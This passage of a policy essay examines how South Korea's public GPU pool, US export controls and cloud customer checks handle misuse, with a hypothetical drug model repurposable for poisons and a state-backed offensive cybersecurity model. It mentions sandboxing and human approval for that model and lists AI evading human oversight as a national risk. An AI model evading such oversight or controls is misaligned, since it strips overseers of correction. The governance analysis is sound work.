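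Customers, by contrast, complain that a provider will learn too much about them. The billing records and basic readings that Heim and colleagues would rely on don't include code or data, so trade secrets are fairly safe. Identity records are still a concern, because a store of passports and login addresses is valuable to thieves, and a dissident who rents a GPU may have good reason not to appear in it.

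The January 2024 proposal was weak on privacy because it covered foreign customers of every size. A student in Lyon who rented one GPU from an American provider for an afternoon would have had to prove her identity. American customers would have faced checks too, since a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking. Limiting full checks to large orders would protect most people's privacy but would miss small customers who do harm.

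Small providers worry about the cost of these checks. A large cloud company can spread the salary of a compliance team over thousands of customers, whereas a firm with 50 servers might need a lawyer for a single order. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because their scheme covers only customers whose work costs tens of millions of dollars or more. This is convincing for work requiring 10^26 operations, or about 31 million GPU-hours on B200s. That work would cost at least 340 billion won at the Korean market prices used earlier, so even an expensive check would be a tiny part of the bill.

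The lower limit in the November rule reaches smaller firms. A provider needs at least 42 eight-GPU B200 servers to exceed it, even if all its customers are Chinese. A firm with 42 servers could avoid most of the compliance work by capping what it rents to Chinese companies, but it would still need to know which customers those are. Exempting small providers would be a mistake, because a customer who wants to avoid questions would go to them first.

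Customers might also move to countries with weaker rules, which is a strong objection to a purely national law. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. The November rule partly avoids the problem because American controls still apply to the chips abroad, so a Chinese customer who moves from Seoul to Jakarta will face the same limit.

It could avoid the limit by moving to the United States. Rogelberg reports that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, has suggested that Chinese companies prefer other countries because American intelligence agencies have more power to collect information inside the United States. If so, the new rule may push some of them to the country where the American government can monitor them best. That could help intelligence agencies, but it wouldn't stop the companies from training models.

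Foreign governments also have an objection, since a Korean ministry, for example, may not want its cloud provider to pass information about customers to Washington. Countries could reduce this worry by having each provider report to its own government, which would share only serious cases. This system would be slower and depend on trust between governments, but without some such arrangement, customers may choose the provider whose government they fear least.

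### Paying customers and public applicants

A cloud provider and a public programme learn different things about the people who use their GPUs.

| Question | Provider with a paying customer | Korean programme with an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Who is it? | Account details and payment records | Application, tax status and research penalties |
| What is the work? | Whatever the customer chooses to say | A plan that experts score |
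| Is the request too large? | Little reason to ask | The committee sets the number |
| Did the work happen? | Only the readings | Readings, interim report and final report |
| What does a refusal cost? | A sale | Nothing, if others are waiting |

The public programme knows much more than a commercial provider about what its GPUs are used for. If the company in Daejeon says that it will train a defect detector, experts read the plan, and somebody later asks to see the detector. If a paying customer gave a commercial provider the same description, nobody would check it. The programme also has no commercial reason to accept a doubtful applicant.

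When a customer spends billions of won, the provider can see which bank accounts the money came from, and an unexpected payer may reveal who is really behind the order. The programme gets no such information about Korean universities, because they pay nothing. It can also learn little from a good research plan about who ultimately controls a company.

The two bodies running the Korean pool each have part of the evidence. KAIT chose the Daejeon company and knows which partners its plan names, while the provider sees the logins. If an employee sold a login to an outsider, the provider would see an unfamiliar address that could belong to a partner, and KAIT might never see the address. KAIT could give the provider a list of approved users for each allocation and require an explanation whenever someone else logs in.

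## Four cases under the three kinds of control

Pool rules cover what a project does, export controls cover where a chip ends up, and customer checks cover who the customer is. All three can apply to the same server. The four cases below all involve 16 B200s in the Korean pool. The recipient is the company in Daejeon in the first three cases and a small drug developer in the last.

### GPUs left idle

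KAIT would see low readings within days because it monitors the pool in real time. Under the threshold planned for 2027, it would need two months of figures before the formal steps could begin. It could then give the GPUs to another project, but the unused hours could not be recovered.

The 2026 rules are less clear about when it may do so. The April guide, *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시 모집 공모 안내서*, requires only that use be below the recipient's plan, but the public notice issued with the guide also requires use to be below a certain level.

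Idle chips don't breach export controls, because they are in the right building with the right owner, and a location check would confirm this. A commercial cloud provider would also see the low usage, but it would have little reason to intervene, because a customer who pays full price and uses little electricity is unusually profitable.

### A service sold from research GPUs

Suppose the Daejeon company again connects three paying factories to one of its servers. The provider could notice the daily pattern within two or three weeks, but KAIT might not see the contracts and invoices that prove a sale until the halfway check or the final report.

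The provider has its own reason to report a company that serves customers on subsidised GPUs. If the company couldn't do this, it would have to rent GPUs at the market price, perhaps from the same provider.

Once someone confirms the misuse, the provider can cut off access the same day, and the state can seek penalties. But the company may still keep the factories after it moves the service elsewhere, and a competitor that lost the contracts on price gets nothing from a surcharge.

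American export controls don't stop a Korean company from selling a service to Korean factories. The company would pass an ordinary customer check because it is registered and has a believable business.

### A barred company with a borrowed login

Suppose the Daejeon company rents its GPUs to a robotics firm in Seoul. The firm belongs to a group in Shenzhen, so it would need an American licence to buy even the older H200s, and BIS refuses such licences by default.

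The pool rules forbid this kind of sharing with any outsider. The provider could spot an unfamiliar login within hours if KAIT had given it a list of approved users. If the firm worked through the Daejeon company's own network, the logins would look normal, and the deal might come to light only through a colleague or a bank record.

BIS probably wouldn't notice, and it might have no case if it did. Sixteen B200s provide less than 5 per cent of the computing power needed to trigger its November rule on remote access. The arrangement might break only the Korean ban on sharing, unless the data centre had other large Chinese customers or the work was for a weapons programme.

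A customer check also works badly here because the account holder is a real Korean company that paid its own fee. The provider can end the firm's access as soon as it finds out, but it can't recover a model that the firm has already downloaded.

### A dangerous model with an approved purpose

The drug developer applies to train a model that searches for new medicines, one of the guide's examples of a strategic field. The model learns to predict which molecules are toxic so that it can avoid them, but someone could use the same predictions to look for poisons. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, cite scientists who made a drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least. The system found several that it predicted to be more toxic than publicly known chemical warfare agents.

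The developer breaks none of the guide's six rules on misuse. It does the research it promised and keeps its GPUs busy, so it might even qualify for more. The readings from those GPUs look like those from any other training run.

The experts who score the application have the best chance of noticing, and they see the application before the project uses any GPUs. But none of the published scoring criteria covers what else the model could do. The next chance comes with the interim report, halfway through the project.

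Export controls would matter only if somebody knew the model was for weapons or military intelligence. A cloud provider can tell how much computation the developer has used but not what the model has learned.

If KAIT stopped the project early, the provider could seal the copy of the model on its servers, but nobody can recall the model once the developer has published it. The Korean rules make publication more likely, because applicants earn points for releasing their results openly, and universities and research institutes must publish their findings in return for free GPUs.

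| Case | Pool rules | Export controls | Customer checks | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle GPUs | KAIT sees low readings within days and can act after about two months | No breach | The provider sees low use but has no reason to act | The lost GPU-hours |
| Paid service | The provider sees a daily pattern within weeks, and KAIT may see invoices after months | No breach | The customer looks like an ordinary business | Sales won with subsidised computing |
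| Barred company | The provider sees strange logins within hours, or possibly never | BIS depends on a tip-off and may have no case | The account holder passes | Copies of a downloaded model |
| Dangerous model | Experts could notice before the start, if somebody asked them to look | A breach only if someone knows of a banned use | The provider sees only the amount of computation | Every published copy |

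### Whether other Korean rules add a safety test

South Korea's AI Basic Act sets safety requirements for very large models, but the drug developer's model is far too small to be covered by them. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that it made South Korea the first country to formally set safety requirements for the most advanced models.

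The requirements apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. Their operators may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). (Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives the threshold as a number of operations per second, but it is a total. Reaching that speed would take about 44 billion B200s.)

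Under a draft notice, operators would have to report within three months of confirmation that the rules apply, one month of a major change or a new risk, and seven days of a serious incident, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The draft uses risk criteria in addition to the threshold. If a system has to meet both the criteria and the threshold, even fewer will qualify.

In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no model in the world had met the standard, and no ordinary recipient in the Korean pool could come close.

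The act sets separate duties for "high-impact" AI, which covers sensitive uses such as health care, including human oversight, documentation and a plan to protect users. These duties could help a patient whose treatment depends on the drug model, but they are poorly suited to assessing whether the model could help a poisoner.

The Korea AI Safety Institute is a public body with relevant expertise. Its *AI Safety Assessment* lists risks that need national attention, including models that could help someone make or acquire chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. KAIT could ask the institute to look at a plan like the drug developer's before the developer starts using the GPUs.

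### Public GPUs for an offensive cybersecurity model

The drug developer is hypothetical, but the Korean government is already supporting a model that could do serious harm in the wrong hands. In September 2026 the science ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to develop AI for cybersecurity. The consortium will train one model for defence and another focused on offensive capabilities, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

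Building both models makes sense because defenders need to find weaknesses before attackers do. LG CNS, the IT services company that manages the project with Naver Cloud, plans to test the two models against each other and train each on what it missed.

Experts scored the bids on technical capability and experience (30 points), development goals (30), and marketability and impact (40), according to Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* (2026). Safety was not a named criterion, though reviewers could have raised it under any of the three.

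The ministry is supplying the consortium with 256 B200s in two five-month stages. Money Today reported that the second stage depends on an interim evaluation. *Two-Way Race Over ‘Proprietary Security AI’… SKT vs. Naver Cloud* (Han, 2026) reports that this evaluation will cover the model's technical level and performance. A model that is better at attacking computers would therefore improve the consortium's chances of keeping its GPUs.

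South Korea's national AI model competition also gives out GPUs in stages. In August the ministry dropped one of the four remaining teams after scoring them on benchmarks (40 points), experts' opinions (35) and users' opinions (25), as 안 reported. Both projects show that a government can make further access depend on a test, and it could use the same procedure for a safety test.

LG CNS does have its own safety plans. Jeon Eun-sook, who runs its security business, told 서 (2026), in *[인터뷰] LG CNS "보안 특화 AI, 글로벌 모델 100% 성능 목표* that the company would isolate the AI in a sandbox, limit its access to other systems, monitor it separately and require a person to approve every high-risk action.

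These are sensible precautions for a service that LG CNS runs itself. But the consortium also intends to release the models as open source for commercial use, according to Financial News' *NAVER Cloud Begins Developing Two 700B-Class Cybersecurity-Specialized AI Models* (2026). Anybody who downloads the offensive model could run it without the sandbox or human approval. The ministry should decide whether the release is safe before it happens, perhaps as part of the interim evaluation.

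The AI Basic Act may or may not require such a review. The consortium is adding 4,000 B200s from Naver Cloud and 256 H200s from LG. At 40 per cent efficiency, all 4,512 GPUs would do about 10^26 operations in ten months, but the work is divided between two models. Each would probably fall short unless the ministry also counted the training of the older models they are based on.

### Proposals for safety conditions

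Heim and Anderljung wrote their submission for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, when the UK government was reviewing its computing needs in 2022. They recommended that any public computing fund use tiered access, in which projects that want more computing have to pass a more demanding review. They reasoned that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and so can do more good and more harm.

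Under the proposal, scientific merit would still count, but so would the researchers' efforts to foresee and prevent risks. South Korea could set this up quite easily, because applicants for 32 or more B200s may already have to attend an interview.

If Korea chose projects for safety review only by the number of GPUs, it would miss the drug developer, which has 16, the minimum allocation. The choice should therefore also depend on the project's subject. The application form could ask whether the model will design molecules or organisms, find ways to break into computer systems, or learn to avoid human control. Most applicants would answer no and face no further questions. If one in ten of the 215 projects in the pool in September had answered yes, reviewers would have had about 22 plans to read.

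The drug developer could then start with access for half of its project. At the existing halfway check, specialists would test what the model can do and how well the developer protects it. If they found a problem, they could require better security, remove a capability, or stop the training. A test only at the end would come too late if the developer had already downloaded the model.

Heim and Anderljung also wanted a public fund to be able to host models behind an application programming interface (API), which lets people use a model without getting a copy. The host can see what people ask for and block some answers, such as any molecule whose predicted toxicity is above a set level.

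Somebody has to provide GPUs to host a model after its training ends, and the host gets a record of every researcher's questions. A hospital may also not want to send confidential data to a model on another organisation's server. Hosting makes sense for the few models that would be dangerous to publish, but it is a waste of money for the Daejeon company's defect detector.

Davies and Vipra suggest several conditions that a public programme could explore, including open publication of findings, sharing of trained models, and safety tests designed with regulators' help. They offer the US National AI Research Resource pilot, which emphasises open science, as a starting point. For the drug model these conditions conflict, because sharing the model could make the safety test pointless. The test should come first, and the programme should be able to waive the duty to share.

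Governments could also give priority to beneficial research. South Korea already favours some of it, as the guide lists disaster prediction and care for older people among its strategic fields. The guide also gives an AI safety department as an example of a research institute department that can apply for its own project. The programme could reserve some GPUs for safety research, as the rented-GPU programme does for early-career researchers.

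### The limited reach of public pools

A fair objection is that a public pool is too small for its conditions to matter. The government's 256 B200s make up less than 6 per cent of the GPUs in the cybersecurity project. Naver Cloud had begun training on 4,000 of its own GPUs before the project officially started, so if the ministry took back its 256, the consortium could carry on with little delay.

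The whole Korean pool is also small compared with the number of chips the largest private users have. ByteDance alone may rent the equivalent of nearly six times as many chips in the United States.

A project that fails a safety review could rent GPUs somewhere else. Adapting a published model may take one server for a week, which would cost about 15 to 30 million won at the market prices implied by the Korean fees. Someone who wants to make a weapon would pay that to avoid an application form, an expert panel and a final report, so the review would mostly burden honest researchers.

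This objection shows that conditions on public GPUs can't replace a law that applies to every developer, but it is a much weaker argument against having any conditions. The government lends GPUs because many universities and start-ups can't afford the market price, so it can't assume that they would all easily pay it. The drug developer, for example, would pay 10 to 20 times as much elsewhere.

Safety conditions are also meant at least as much for well-intentioned users as for malicious ones. The drug developer may never have considered that its model could find poisons. If a reviewer pointed this out, the developer would have strong reason to store the model more carefully rather than move to another provider.

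Public programmes are also getting larger. The Korean government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in 2027 in a project to compete with leading Chinese open models, and most of the money would buy 10,000 Vera Rubins (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Even if a Vera Rubin were no faster than a B200, 10,000 of them could do 10^26 operations in about four months, so the AI Basic Act's safety duties could apply to the project's model.

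The government would have far more influence over this project than over Naver Cloud's cybersecurity models. It intends to take equity and could make its investment conditional on a safety review before release. The companies would have some bargaining power too, because they have to match the government's money. Both sides would find it easier to agree on a review before training starts than after they have a finished model to sell.

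### Academic freedom and political priorities

Researchers worry instead that a safety review would give the state another way to choose which questions they may study. A university lab that depends on free GPUs can't easily ignore a refusal. Officials could also call research unsafe when it is merely embarrassing. Heim and Anderljung suggest giving outsiders access to AI systems that public bodies use to identify suspected tax fraud. A researcher who wanted to show that such a system was unfair might have to ask the same government for GPUs.

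Safety researchers could suffer as well. To learn how a model deceives people or breaks into computers, they sometimes have to train one that does. A blanket ban on dangerous capabilities would stop their work first, while a company with its own GPUs could continue. Other researchers might avoid a sensitive subject because they don't want to wait for a panel, and nobody would count the projects they never proposed.

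Political priorities already influence who gets GPUs. The Korean guide's strategic fields include autonomous decisions for drones and unmanned warships, and AI that helps Korean entertainment spread abroad. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, expects governments to seek more control over the most advanced models. The Korea Times quotes him as saying, "They're almost like nuclear weapons." A government that thinks about AI this way may find it hard to keep a safety review separate from its military and industrial plans.

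Heim and Anderljung themselves doubted that a central planner would choose better than researchers. They asked the UK government to consider giving researchers money to spend on staff, data or computing as they saw fit. Researchers would have more freedom, but the government would lose the bulk discounts it can negotiate and would find it harder to attach conditions to a particular training run.

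The best reply to these worries is to keep the review narrow. Universities already accept extra precautions for work with dangerous pathogens, and most of those precautions concern how a lab does the work. A GPU programme could similarly limit its review to a short, published list of dangerous capabilities, which would exclude research that is only politically embarrassing. It could ask how the researchers will store the model, who can use it and whether they will release it. A researcher who studies deceptive models could get GPUs on the condition that the models stay on a secure server.

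Who makes the decisions matters as much as the list. Davies and Vipra recommend that independent bodies manage public computing, with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies, and clear rules on conflicts of interest. They proposed this mainly to resist industry lobbying, but it would also help against pressure from ministers. In South Korea, the members would need to be appointed independently of the science ministry, because the ministry wants the projects under review to succeed.

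Applicants would also need written reasons for a refusal, a right of appeal to different reviewers, and a deadline for decisions. If the reviewers hadn't answered within two weeks, the project could start on its first stage, which would limit the delay and the risk. The programme could publish the number of refusals each year by subject. If it kept rejecting studies of government systems while approving autonomous weapons, researchers and members of parliament could see the pattern and challenge it.
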